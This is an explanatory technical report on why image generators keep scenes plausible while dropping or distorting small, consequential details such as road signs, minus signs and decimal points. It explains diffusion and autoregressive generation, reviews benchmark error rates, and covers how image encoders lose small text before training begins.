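# Why generative models drop small high-stakes details while preserving overall plausibility

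## How an image generator works, and what counts as a small high-stakes detail

An image generator is a computer program that makes a new picture from a written description, called a prompt. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week with that company's products alone. Many of these pictures would pass for photographs. But a generator can produce a convincing scene with one small element missing or wrong, and occasionally most of the scene's meaning depends on that element.

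A street scene 1024 pixels wide and 1024 pixels high includes a no-entry sign at the mouth of a side road. The sign is 16 pixels wide and fits in a square of 256 pixels, or 0.024% of the picture's 1,048,576. If the sign vanishes, the rest of the scene, including the parked cars, shop fronts and afternoon light, can stay exactly the same. But a driver who trusts the picture would turn into oncoming traffic instead of driving past.

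Objects of that size are common in some uses of generated images. *TOGBench* (Jeong, You and Kim, 2026) gave a generator the layouts of 500 real aerial photographs, in which objects such as cars, ships and storage tanks have a median size of about 12 pixels across. Jeong, You and Kim write that current models often omit or distort such objects.

### Plausibility and fidelity

Judging a generated image takes two separate standards, plausibility and fidelity. Plausibility is how much an output looks like a typical real example, whether or not it is correct. Fidelity is how closely the output matches the user's request or the source it should reproduce.

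Generative modeling typically means estimating p(x), the probability distribution of the real data, with a model p_θ(x) ≈ p(x), where θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts (De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2024, *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models*). A model that does this well produces plausible images. Many street photographs include a no-entry sign and many do not, so both kinds of scene are probable under any good estimate of p(x), and a viewer can tell that a requested sign is missing only by comparing the picture with the prompt. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (Xu, Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that a poster or infographic can look plausible overall and still have illegible text or missing content.

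The sign can fail in four ways. It can be absent, leaving a bare pole or wall, and "omission" will refer only to this case. It can be malformed, appearing as a red disc whose white bar has broken in two or as a pinkish smear on a post. It can be replaced by a different sign, such as a perfectly drawn speed limit. It can also be duplicated, so that a second no-entry sign closes the main road, which should be open.

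Some of these failures are harder to catch than others. A smeared sign gives the viewer a hint that something went wrong, but a missing sign leaves no trace, and a replaced one may look better than the rest of the picture.

Researchers who grade generated images draw similar lines. Jeong and colleagues score separately whether an object is present, whether it has the right class, and whether its size and appearance match those of real objects. They also count objects that nobody requested. Object detectors found 10.1 things per image outside the requested positions in their baseline generator's output, against 4.7 in real photographs, so some of these detections have nothing to do with the generator. *SalArt-VQA* (2026), a test built on flawed generated images, has separate labels for a wrong number of small parts, a warped or smeared part, and wrong or unreadable symbols. The categories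 can overlap in practice. In *TOGBench*, a smudge counts as missing if the detectors do not recognize it with enough confidence, although a person might call it malformed.

### From training image to finished picture

Most current generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in steps until an image is left. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026) divides such a system into three parts: a text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers; a denoiser, the network that removes the noise; and a pair of networks that translate between pixels and a smaller grid of numbers called a latent.

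Nearly all large image generators work on latents and never handle pixels directly, according to *Generative Models* (2026). An image encoder first compresses every training picture into a latent. MOSS-Image uses the unmodified encoder from FLUX.2, a generator by Black Forest Labs. The MOSS-Image denoiser receives a 1024-by-1024 picture as 4,096 token cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels, so the no-entry sign fills about one cell.

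Next comes the noise. The standard recipe is that of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, who worked on pixels, though the same formula serves for latents. Let x_0 be the clean image and ε a set of random numbers from a bell curve, one for each number in the image. The noisy version at step t is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε

ᾱ_t ("alpha bar") sets the noise level. A value near 1 leaves the image almost untouched, and a value near 0 leaves almost pure noise. The squares of the two multipliers always add up to one, which keeps the overall spread of the numbers roughly constant. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. On their schedule, image and noise have equal strength at around step 260, and by step 1,000 the multiplier on the image has fallen to about 0.006. The formula also gives the noisy image at any step directly, without adding the noise bit by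 bit, which reduces the computation needed for training.

The denoiser then learns to estimate the noise. In each round of training, a program picks an image, a random step and fresh noise, mixes them by the formula, and feeds the result to the network ε_θ. The loss, the number that training pushes down, is the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate:

L = E ‖ ε − ε_θ(x_t, t) ‖²

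Here E stands for the average over images, steps and noise, and the double bars add up the squared errors over the whole grid, with every position counting the same. Ho and colleagues derived this from a longer expression, a bound on the probability of the data, and dropped its step-by-step weights because the images came out better without them. Estimating the noise amounts to estimating the clean image, since anyone who knows x_t and ε can solve the first formula for x_0:

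x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε_θ) / √ᾱ_t

Many current systems use a variant called flow matching. It mixes the image x_0 and the noise ε linearly, x_σ = (1−σ)·x_0 + σ·ε, with σ running from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The network learns to estimate the difference ε − x_0, called the velocity, and the loss is again a squared error. This report treats the two methods as one family.

Captions provide the link between the picture and a request. Each training image has a caption, which the text encoder converts into a list of vectors c. The denoiser receives c as a further input, ε_θ(x_t, t, c). In MOSS-Image, the text encoder is an existing language model, Qwen3.5-9B, and its vectors pass through the same attention layers as the image cells. In attention, each element takes in a weighted mix of information from the others, so the vectors for "no-entry sign" can affect any cell of the picture. MOSS-Image's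 training captions vary in length, from a short sentence to a detailed description that includes any visible text.

To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and runs the process backward. With flow matching, one step from noise level σ down to a lower level σ′ is

x_σ′ = x_σ + (σ′ − σ) · v(x_σ, σ, c)

where v is the velocity that the network estimates. Going from σ = 1.0 to σ′ = 0.9, for example, means subtracting a tenth of the estimated velocity. The program then runs the network again on the slightly cleaner result, and so on down to zero. In the cell where the no-entry sign belongs, the numbers move over these steps from static toward values that will become a red disc, or toward values that will become brick wall. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so the same prompt can yield the sign on one attempt and lose it on the next.

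Last, the image decoder turns the finished grid back into pixels. In the standard design, it receives only the grid, not the prompt.

### Token-by-token generators, and planning in text

The other main family works the way a language model writes. A tokenizer replaces each patch of the image with an entry from a fixed vocabulary of visual codes, which makes the picture a sequence z_1, z_2, …, z_n. A network then learns the probability of each code given the prompt and all the codes before it:

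p(z_1, …, z_n | c) = p(z_1 | c) · p(z_2 | z_1, c) · … · p(z_n | z_1, …, z_{n−1}, c)

An autoregressive model generates an image by sampling one code after another and passing the whole sequence to a decoder. *LogicVal* (2026), a benchmark of how well generators satisfy stated constraints, classifies OpenAI's GPT Image as autoregressive, Qwen-Image as a diffusion model, and FLUX.1-dev as a flow-matching model. It leaves Google's Gemini unclassified because Google has not published enough about its design.

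A growing number of systems also plan in text before they generate an image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that adds reasoning and web search to image generation. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates* reports that Google's Nano Banana Pro has the same capability. In MOSS-Image, the plan is a structured list of elements, each with its literal text and a box giving its position. GPT-6, a language model from OpenAI, writes this list by expanding the user's request. For the street scene, the list could include the no-entry sign and the exact place where it should hang.

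Human raters who compared MOSS-Image pictures in pairs clearly preferred the ones made from layout lists. On a chess-style rating scale, those pictures scored 1,623, while pictures made from users' short requests scored 1,082. Much of that gain seems to come from the added detail alone, since pictures made from a simple expansion of the request, with no layout planning, scored 1,541.

Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) tested this more directly in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*. They took BAGEL, a model that writes a passage of reasoning before it draws, and swapped that passage for other texts while holding everything else fixed, including the prompt and random seed. Their test prompts described an object without naming it, and a judge model scored the images from 0 to 2. BAGEL's own reasoning, which averaged 131 words, raised the score by 0.40 points compared with no text. Empty photographic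 advice of about the same length added nothing. A 30-word description from a small, unrelated language model added 0.34 points, within the margin of error of BAGEL's own reasoning. They conclude that the generator uses the text as a more exact specification of what to draw, not as a plan to carry out.

Planning in text before drawing does not help every system. In *Thinking in Pictures* (2026), it raised BAGEL's score from 33.6 to 39.7 out of 100 and the score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image from 59.1 to 66.5, but a third system, built on Qwen-Image-Edit, showed no significant gain.

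### Size in pixels and weight in meaning

An element's size in pixels has no fixed relation to its importance. On a freezer label in a generated product photo, the minus sign in "−18 °C" may be a bar ten pixels long and two high. Without it, the recommended storage temperature for the fish becomes room temperature. The decimal point in "2.5 mg" on a medicine box can be three pixels by three, less than a thousandth of a percent of a 1024-by-1024 image, and losing it multiplies the stated dose by ten. A police badge on a dark jacket takes up about as much room as the no-entry sign, and it may be the only visible difference between an officer and a private guard. The sky can fill a third of the street scene, but changing it from blue to gray has no consequence for the driver.

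The stakes of an error are its consequences for whoever uses the output, regardless of how noticeable the error is. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), human raters grade images on four criteria. One is visual errors, scored from 1 (severe artifacts that ruin the image) to 5 (no visible artifacts), and the instructions give a garbled spelling of "diabetes" as an example of a flaw. A medicine box with that garbled word loses points, but a box that shows the wrong dose, "25 mg", in clean type can earn a 5 for visual errors. The mistake goes unpenalized unless the rater catches it under another criterion.

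How much a detail matters also depends on how the image is used. A street scene on a novel's cover can do without its no-entry sign, but a question in a theory test for learner drivers may be about that sign. People often use generated aerial photographs to train software that finds vehicles or ships. Jeong and colleagues warn that images with malformed or misplaced tiny objects have little value for this training and can even make the software worse.

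## How often generated images get text, counts and symbols wrong

Error rates for small details have fallen a lot since 2024, though unevenly, and the figures depend heavily on how strictly graders mark the images.

### Open models from 2023 and 2024

Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025), in *FineGRAIN*, sorted users' complaints about image generators into 27 failure modes, such as wrong counts, misspelled text and colors on the wrong object. They wrote 25 to 30 prompts by hand for each mode and used them to generate more than 3,750 images with five open models: FLUX.1-dev, three members of the Stable Diffusion 3 family, and the older Stable Diffusion XL. A person then recorded whether each image showed the failure its prompt targeted, ignoring the image's overall look and any other mistakes, so a picture with the right number of bananas would pass the counting test even if the plate was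 misshapen.

All five models scored 0% on counting and on long text. On short text, success rates ranged from 64% for FLUX.1-dev to 0% for Stable Diffusion XL. Color was easier for some models. Given prompts such as a red sheep driving a white car, FLUX.1-dev put the colors on the right objects in 93% of images and Stable Diffusion 3.5 did so in 97%. Over all 27 modes, FLUX.1-dev succeeded in 51% of images and Stable Diffusion XL in 21%.

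Prompts leave more room for variation in color than in count. Many shades of red would satisfy a request for a red sheep, but a plate with four bananas is wrong if the prompt asked for three, however good the bananas look.

The zero for counting comes from prompts that Hayes and colleagues wrote to provoke failures. Their sample prompt for this category asks for exactly two red apples and precisely three yellow bananas, so a single image has to get two counts right. In a separate comparison, they varied the number of objects. FLUX.1-dev succeeded in 65.5% of images with one object, 10.3% with two and 3.4% with three (19, 3 and 1 of 29 attempts). The samples are small, but the fall from 19 to 3 is too large to attribute to chance. Some earlier tests had suggested much better results. On GenAI-Bench, an older benchmark, Stable Diffusion XL did well on counting. Hayes and colleagues attribute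 this to lax checking, because GenAI-Bench used a vision-language model (a language model that also reads images) as the judge and gave it the original prompt along with the picture, which hinted at the expected answer.

Image generators get longer text wrong more often. Across the five models, the wording was right in 52% of images when the prompt asked for three tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), 13.6% at ten tokens, 0.8% at twenty and none at fifty. Part of this drop occurs because more tokens have to be right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all n right with probability pⁿ. FLUX.1-dev's 84% at three tokens implies p ≈ 0.94, which would give 56% at ten tokens and 31% at twenty. The measured rates were 40% and 4%, so individual tokens also became less reliable as the text grew, with the implied p falling to 0.85 at twenty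 tokens. One likely reason is that longer text in a picture of fixed size usually means smaller letters.

Text in a generated image can be wrong and still look plausible. One prompt asked for a welcome sign that included the line "Each stone, each artifact tells a story of a time long past." According to the automated judge, the sign in the picture said "Each story, art, and artifact tells a tale of our past." The letters are fine and the sentence nearly makes sense, so a visitor who hadn't seen the prompt would probably take it for clumsy writing by the museum.

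### Marking images like exam papers

Researchers have since run the FineGRAIN prompts on more models, and Stanford AIMS Lab's online database, *FineGRAIN (T2I)*, holds human verdicts on 17 models and 760 prompts. Ten of the models are newer than the original five, including OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, Google's Nano Banana 2, FLUX.2 pro and Qwen-Image. The lab publishes verdicts for individual prompts but no success rate for each model, so a different test gives a clearer picture of recent progress.

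*GenExam* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests image generators with prompts modeled on the drawing questions in college exams. It has 1,000 prompts in ten subjects, from mathematics to music, with an average length of 75 words. Each prompt comes with a correct reference image and an average of 6.9 yes-or-no scoring questions, such as whether a molecule contains exactly eight carbon atoms.

The language model GPT-5 does the marking, with the reference image in view. Each scoring point carries a weight, and the weights for one prompt add up to 1. The semantic correctness C of an image is the sum of the weights of the points it gets right. GPT-5 also gives the image 0, 1 or 2 for spelling (S), for logical consistency (L), meaning whether labels and marks agree with each other, and for readability (R). Wang and colleagues turn these marks into two scores. With the three smaller marks scaled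 to run from 0 to 1, the relaxed score of an image is

relaxed = 0.7 · C + 0.1 · S/2 + 0.1 · L/2 + 0.1 · R/2

A model's strict score is the percentage of its images that earn every scoring point, meaning C = 1 and S = L = R = 2.

If a diagram has seven equally weighted scoring points, and the generator gets six right and draws everything neatly, the diagram's relaxed score is 0.7 × 6/7 + 0.3 = 0.90, but its strict score is 0. Wang and colleagues justify the strict rule with the example of a chemical structure, where one wrong atom makes the whole drawing wrong.

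They tested 17 models. For five of them, the table gives the strict score and then the relaxed score, in percent.

| Model | Mathematics | Chemistry | Geography | Music | All ten subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 55.6 / 86.3 | 60.2 / 88.7 | 75.8 / 96.5 | 61.5 / 91.0 | 70.2 / 93.0 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | 26.5 / 65.8 | 39.0 / 78.1 | 60.6 / 92.5 | 29.2 / 70.8 | 42.5 / 81.5 |
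| GPT-Image-1 (OpenAI) | 7.9 / 51.9 | 13.6 / 53.4 | 15.9 / 73.9 | 9.2 / 52.7 | 13.1 / 62.2 |
| FLUX.2 dev (open) | 2.6 / 31.6 | 4.2 / 33.2 | 3.0 / 62.6 | 0.0 / 33.4 | 2.4 / 42.3 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 (open) | 0.0 / 27.9 | 0.8 / 23.2 | 6.1 / 56.6 | 0.0 / 28.3 | 1.5 / 35.3 |

The gap between the two scores is more informative about small details than either score alone. Nano Banana Pro's mathematics figures earn 86% of the available credit, yet 44% of them contain at least one error that fails the strict rule. FLUX.2 dev shows the same pattern with lower scores. Its geography figures earn 63% of the credit, but only 3% are fully correct. At a glance, a teacher would think most of these figures were roughly fine.

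Compounding accounts for much of the failure rate here too. With 6.9 scoring points per prompt, a model that gets each point right 95% of the time, independently, produces a fully correct image about 70% of the time, which is Nano Banana Pro's overall strict score.

Leading closed models such as Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-1.5 have near-perfect spelling and readability, so most of their remaining errors are in the content, such as a cleanly drawn label or line that is wrong. Open models still make basic drawing errors, such as a blurred letter on a map, an extra axis on a graph or scrambled words. Wang and colleagues describe a history question on which FLUX.2 dev marked the right regions for Egypt, Iran, India and China but did not put the right graphics inside them. They conclude that such models often have the necessary knowledge but cannot carry it over into the picture.

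The closed models make fewer errors, but these are harder to notice because a neatly drawn wrong sign or a tidy graph with its intercept in the wrong place looks correct.

*ImagenWorld*, which used human raters, found that the models it tested did well on artworks and photorealistic scenes and worse on symbolic and text-heavy images such as screenshots and information graphics.

GPT-5 makes some marking mistakes, and the strict score is sensitive to them. Wang and colleagues had five experts mark 250 images by GPT-Image-1, and GPT-5's semantic correctness scores differed from the experts' by 0.10 on average. One scoring point is worth about 0.145 on average, so the typical disagreement is around two-thirds of a point, and a single misread point is enough to turn a pass into a fail or the reverse. The models' ranking should still hold because the gaps between them are wide, but a difference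 of two or three percentage points between two models probably means little.

The strict rule also passes some images with tiny errors, because a mark of 2 for spelling, consistency or readability allows them. If a generated graph loses a minus sign, the image fails only when a scoring point covers that sign or when GPT-5 detects the error and rates it as serious. The true share of flawless images may therefore be a little lower than the strict scores.

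### Molecules, musical notes and road signs

Chemistry and music both rely on notation, in which a small mark has a fixed meaning. The scoring points for a structural formula can cover the number of each kind of atom, the bonds and the functional groups, which are the clusters of atoms that determine how a molecule reacts. For a musical score, they can cover every note. Nano Banana Pro got 60% of the chemistry images and 62% of the music images fully right, compared with 98% in history. GPT-Image-1.5 got 39% of the chemistry images and 29% of the music images fully right. No open model produced a fully correct music image.

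Neither FineGRAIN nor GenExam has a category for road signs, flags or emblems, so neither gives an error rate for the no-entry sign. The sign is much simpler than a line of music and far more common in photographs, but it is also tiny within its picture, while an exam figure usually fills the frame. We therefore can't tell from the GenExam scores whether the sign is easier or harder to generate correctly than an exam figure.

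### GPT Image 2 and its successors, and Google's newest models

The closed models in the GenExam table date from 2025. OpenAI has since released Images 2.0 in April 2026, Images 2.5 in September and Images 2.6 in November. Google has followed Nano Banana Pro with Nano Banana 2, Nano Banana 2.1 and, on December 8, 2026, Nano Banana 3.

Recent image models from OpenAI and Google have aimed partly at small details. OpenAI said that Images 2.0 could render small text, icons, interface elements and dense compositions, which it listed as elements that often break image models (PetaPixel, *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think*, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports more accurate content in images with real-world information, and says the model is more likely to retain individual details when instructions become more specific. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*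 also reports more accurate and better laid-out infographics. Alessio and Segaran (2026), in *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images*, call the new model Google's most precise. Keverenge (2026), in *Google launches Nano Banana 3 with precise image editing*, lists improved control over fonts and colors. She also writes that users of editing tools are commonly frustrated when changing one small detail alters parts of the picture they were happy with, and that Google had already made progress on this with version 2.1.

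These descriptions of improvement include no error rates. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* is more informative about what can still go wrong. It recommends that users put required wording in quotation marks, spell unusual words and brand names letter by letter, and then check the spelling in the result. For slides, it recommends checking each number and any extra percentage the model has added on its own. A sample prompt for a biology handout includes an instruction to avoid tiny text. The guide also recommends that businesses track failures, retries and the cost per accepted image. This advice would be unnecessary if the model always got the details right, but it is as consistent with an error rate of 2% as with one of 20%.

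In the guide, the complexity setting controls how much the model plans before it renders, and the quality setting controls how much fine detail it can render. When the layout is right but small text is hard to read, OpenAI advises leaving complexity alone and comparing quality settings. OpenAI's *Image generation*, its general guide for developers, recommends more planning for dense text, complex layouts and relationships between objects, but warns that more planning can also introduce unwanted changes. In the street scene, a no-entry sign on the wrong corner would be a reason to raise complexity, while a smeared sign would be a reason to raise quality.

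The late-2025 scores and this advice give a rough idea of how well image models perform at the end of 2026. The best closed models probably get a shop name or a short label right nearly every time, since Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-1.5 already had near-perfect spelling. Dense pages and very small lettering still need a human check. Maps and technical diagrams are in between. Nano Banana Pro drew three-quarters of its geography figures without a strict error, and GPT-Image-1.5 more than tripled its predecessor's overall strict score, so the 2026 models should do better again, though how much better is a guess. Accuracy on large counts is the least certain. FineGRAIN's comparison by number of objects ended at three, and GenExam folds counting into its other scoring points, so neither gives a rate for, say, twelve windows on a facade.

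The open models are further behind. FLUX.2 dev and Qwen-Image-2512 led the open models in GenExam with strict scores below 3%.

### Whether the errors come from the design

*Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, a survey by Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026), argues that the design of leading image generators contains "a fundamental flaw: an inability to handle logical composition," and that more scale will not fix it. The survey concentrates on negation ("no flowers"), counting ("exactly three red apples") and spatial relations ("to the left of a vase"). According to the survey, models that are accurate on each of these alone fail badly when one prompt combines them.

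Vatsa and colleagues attribute counting errors partly to attention, which processes everything in parallel as continuous quantities and has no step for counting objects one by one. They say the number of objects is therefore represented only implicitly, across the network's weights. They report that counting errors grow with the number of objects n roughly as n^β, with β between 1.2 and 1.5, so doubling the number of objects would multiply the error rate by about 2.3 to 2.8. This rule can only hold while errors are fairly rare, because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

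Another part of their explanation is the training data. By their figures, fewer than 2% of training samples show more than five objects, fewer than 5% have complex spatial arrangements, and captions seldom contain a negation. Samples that combine all three are therefore very rare.

They also appeal to the theory of computation. Finding an arrangement that satisfies many spatial constraints at once is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays efficient on every large case. This is the weakest of the arguments, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases among very large problems. A prompt for a street with one sign and six cars is a tiny problem that a child could solve with a pencil, so NP-hardness does not explain why a generator fails on it.

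To measure the collapse, Vatsa and colleagues define an interference ratio:

ρ = (rate at which the model satisfies all constraints together) / (product of its rates on each constraint alone)

If the constraints do not interfere with one another, ρ is 1, and if combining them makes each one harder, ρ is below 1. In the survey's example, a model succeeds 70% of the time on counting, on position and on negation separately. Without interference, it would satisfy all three 0.7³ ≈ 34% of the time. With ρ = 0.58, the rate falls to 20%. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from testing a model. The survey's pictures of real failures come from GPT-Image-1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok Imagine, on prompts such as a parking lot with eight rows of spaces, five of them completely full, two entrances on perpendicular sides and three light poles that are not in a line.

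GenExam's strict score is a check on the claim that current designs cannot meet several requirements at once, because an image passes only if it meets about seven. If the claim were true, strict scores would stay near zero even as drawing quality improved. Open models do score near zero, but Nano Banana Pro scores 70% overall and 98% in history, and scores rose from 13% to 42% between two successive OpenAI models.

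The scores also allow a crude test of whether requirements interfere with each other. If a model's relaxed score approximates the share of scoring points it gets right, and the points are independent, Nano Banana Pro's 93.0% implies that 0.93^6.9, or about 61%, of its images are fully right. The actual figure is 70%. For GPT-Image-1.5, the same calculation gives 24%, and the actual figure is 42%. Both models satisfy all the requirements together more often than independence predicts. However, a model that gets easy prompts entirely right and hard ones mostly wrong would also exceed this prediction, even if the requirements within each hard prompt interfere. The GenExam averages therefore show no sign of a general collapse, but they leave open whether interference occurs within particular difficult prompts.

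GenExam tests negation least directly because it has no separate score for it, but FineGRAIN does. FLUX.1-dev, the best of the five models overall, respected negations in only 25% of images, while three of the others, including Stable Diffusion XL, did so in 46%. But those models are old now, and the prompts are demanding, such as a sunny city park with no trees, grass, children or animals.

The survey's claim could still hold in a weaker form, that an image network working straight from the prompt composes badly, if the leading models' recent gains came from a new design that plans the image before drawing it. Vatsa and colleagues themselves list systems in which a language model works out a layout first as a promising direction. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to say whether Images 2.0 uses diffusion, token-by-token generation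 or a mixture. The open models' scores do not settle the question either, because their failures in GenExam include blurred letters and scrambled words, which have nothing to do with logic. Planning alone also does not fix a weak image network. BAGEL's relaxed score in GenExam was 12.9% with its written reasoning and 11.4% without it, and it produced no fully correct images either way.

So the survey's strong claim no longer fits the best closed models. But even if requirements never interfere with one another, errors in individual details add up. At 95% accuracy per detail, a street scene with twenty specified details comes out entirely right only 36% of the time, and the no-entry sign is wrong or missing in one picture out of twenty.

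## What the image encoder discards before training begins

Developers usually train the image encoder and decoder together, then freeze both before training the denoiser. If the pair blurs or drops a detail, the denoiser never receives a clean example of it.

### From pixels to cells and back

A color picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels consists of 3,145,728 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A common type of encoder divides each side by 8, leaving a grid of 128 by 128 latent cells. Each cell holds a fixed number of values, called channels. The FLUX.1 encoder has 16 channels, so the picture shrinks to 262,144 numbers, a twelfth of the original count.

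The decoder D reverses the encoder E, and the two are trained to make the reconstructed picture x̂ = D(E(x)) match the original x. The usual loss adds differences in pixel values to differences in the features that an image-recognition network computes from the two pictures. Both terms are averages over the whole picture.

The no-entry sign in the street scene covers four latent cells when it lines up with the grid and touches nine when it does not. In the aligned case, the encoder turns the sign's 768 pixel values into 64 numbers. The denoiser then usually joins each two-by-two block of latent cells into one token covering 16 by 16 pixels. This step alone loses no information, because it only puts the block's 64 numbers side by side.

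A letter 6 pixels high is harder to preserve. It is about 4 pixels wide, so it fits inside one latent cell with room for part of the next letter, and a token cell can hold two lines of three such letters. The 16 numbers in the latent cell have to record the letter's identity and position, the colors of ink and paper, and any blur or shadow. At this size, an "e" differs from a "c" by a bar one pixel thick.

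Information about a patch can also spread into neighboring cells, which helps the decoder somewhat. In *Where Does Generative Difficulty Reside?*, Plocher, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) removed single cells from compressed pictures and decoded the rest. With the Stable Diffusion encoder they tested, the damage extended beyond the patch that the missing cell covered.

### Why the decoder sets a ceiling

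The denoiser learns to produce grids like those the encoder makes from real photographs, so the best result to expect from the decoder is D(E(x)), a real photograph after compression and decompression. If that process turns a 6-pixel "e" into a gray blob, even a perfect denoiser will produce gray blobs for text that small.

The ceiling limits how reliably the generator can draw a detail. The decoder might turn some unusual grid into a crisp letter, and a generator could produce that grid by luck, but nothing in its training steers it there. The damage can also distort what the generator learns. If the encoder turns small no-entry signs into pink smudges, then captions that mention the sign are paired with smudges, and the model learns to draw a smudge when asked for the sign. *TokBench* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about faces.

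Because of this ceiling, researchers can test an encoder and decoder without any generator. They compress a real picture, decompress it, and check what survived.

### How much small text survives

Wu and colleagues tested whether words stay readable after encoding and decoding, using 6,000 pictures containing 76,126 words, taken from street photographs, receipts, scanned documents and infographics. They kept only words that a text-recognition program read correctly in the original pictures. After each picture had gone through an encoder and decoder, the program read the words again, and a word counted as correct only if every character matched, including capitalization.

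The table gives the percentage of words that stayed readable in 1024 by 1024 pixel images. Size is the word's length in pixels divided by its number of letters, so a letter 6 pixels high belongs at the bottom of the smallest class or just below it. "Continuous" encoders store ordinary numbers in each cell, while "discrete" encoders store codes from a fixed list, as token-by-token generators require.

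| Encoder | Type | Cell width (pixels) | 5–10 pixels per letter | 10–20 | Over 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (resized picture only) | – | – | 95.2 | 98.4 | 99.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev | continuous | 8 | 83.7 | 96.8 | 98.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | continuous | 8 | 74.9 | 95.8 | 98.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | continuous | 8 | 31.4 | 75.8 | 96.3 |
| VA-VAE | continuous | 16 | 25.1 | 69.5 | 93.8 |
| Open-MAGVIT2 | discrete | 8 | 35.3 | 78.9 | 94.8 |
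| LlamaGen | discrete | 8 | 25.4 | 71.6 | 94.6 |
| LlamaGen | discrete | 16 | 3.3 | 10.6 | 67.6 |

Nearly all of these encoders handle large letters well, and they differ mostly on small ones. In the two LlamaGen rows, which use the same design, doubling the cell width cuts the share of readable small words from a quarter to a thirtieth.

Compression degrades small faces in a similar way. A face-recognition network measured how similar each face was before and after compression, with 1 meaning identical. In images 512 pixels wide, faces about 25 to 50 pixels across scored 0.71 with FLUX.1's encoder, 0.28 with LlamaGen's 8-pixel version and 0.11 with its 16-pixel version, a score so low that the reconstructed face is effectively a different person's.

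The averages can hide difficult cases. *Efficient Scene-Text Refinement via Pixel-Space Grouped Image Generation* (2026) shows a character about 20 pixels high that is hard to recognize after the encoders of Stable Diffusion, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image compress it, although most words of that size remain readable in *TokBench*.

Symbols can disappear too. In *VTBench*, Lin, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested mainly discrete encoders and found that compression blurred or removed the red crosses on some ambulances. The rest of the vehicle still looks like an ambulance, which makes this the closest published case to the no-entry sign.

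Their results also show that discrete codes can preserve text if there are enough of them. On pictures of academic abstracts, LlamaGen's 16-pixel encoder for text-to-image models had a character error rate of 90%. The Infinity model's discrete encoder, which describes each picture with several layers of codes, had an error rate of 0.2%, the same as FLUX.1's continuous encoder. Part of this gap comes from picture size, because Lin and colleagues ran LlamaGen at 512 by 512 pixels and the other two at 1024 by 1024.

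These tests don't include road signs, but letters of similar size give a rough guide. FLUX.1's encoder keeps 97% of words readable when their letters are 10 to 20 pixels wide, and a red disc with a white bar is simpler than most words. If a generator built on that encoder leaves the sign out, the cause is probably something other than compression. A 16-pixel discrete encoder keeps only 11% of such words readable, so compression alone could explain the loss there.

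### Training an encoder to care about text

Yue, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *InsightTok* that discrete encoders lose text and faces partly because the standard loss does little to penalize these errors. Text and faces often fill a small part of the image, so errors there barely change a loss averaged over the whole image.

They kept the standard loss and added two terms. For the text term, a detector finds each word in the training picture. The training program cuts out that word from both the original and the decompressed picture, scales both pieces to the same size, and passes them through a text-recognition network. The loss for word n, L_n, is the squared difference between the network's internal features for the two pieces, averaged over five of its layers. The total is

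L_text = Σ_n [Area(b_n) / Area(x)] · L_n

where b_n is the box around the word and x is the whole picture. The face term works the same way with a face-recognition network.

The encoder represents each 16-by-16-pixel cell with one of 16,384 codes, or 14 bits, so a single code covers an area as large as the no-entry sign. At 512 by 512 pixels, 53.1% of *TokBench* words stayed readable, compared with 24.2% for the best earlier encoder with the same cell size and number of codes. Among the smallest words, 16.4% stayed readable, compared with 2.3%. Pixel accuracy on ordinary photographs did not decline.

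In a smaller experiment, Yue and colleagues applied the new terms only to the decoder and kept the encoder and its codes frozen. The share of readable words rose from 23.5% to only 24.2%, compared with 40.6% when they trained the whole system. This is good evidence for the ceiling, because a decoder cannot recover letters that the codes no longer describe.

The improvement carried over to generated pictures. Yue and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter token-by-token generators on the same data, one with LlamaGen's encoder and one with their own, and asked both for paragraphs of 100 to 300 characters on a blank background. The generator with LlamaGen's encoder scored 79.9% and the one with the new encoder scored 95.8%, where 100% means every character is right. The new encoder is also a much larger network, so the added loss terms may not account for the whole gain.

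The method has two limits for small high-stakes details. First, the formula weights words by area, so a word the size of the no-entry sign gets 0.024% of the weight of a word that fills the picture. Yue and colleagues tried weighting all words equally, which made slightly more text readable (55.2%) but lowered the quality of everything else. Second, each term improves only the content it targets. Training with the text term alone left face similarity unchanged at 0.27, and training with the face term alone left text unchanged. A no-entry sign or a police badge would probably need its own term.

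### Channels per cell

Developers can also keep more detail by storing more numbers in each cell. Zhang, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in the *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report*, describe the capacity of a compressed picture as

N = C · H · W / f²

where H and W are the picture's height and width in pixels, f is the cell width and C is the number of channels. An encoder with 8-pixel cells and 16 channels has the same capacity as one with 16-pixel cells and 64 channels, but the second has a quarter as many cells. Fewer cells make the generator much cheaper to train, because the cost of attention grows with the square of their number.

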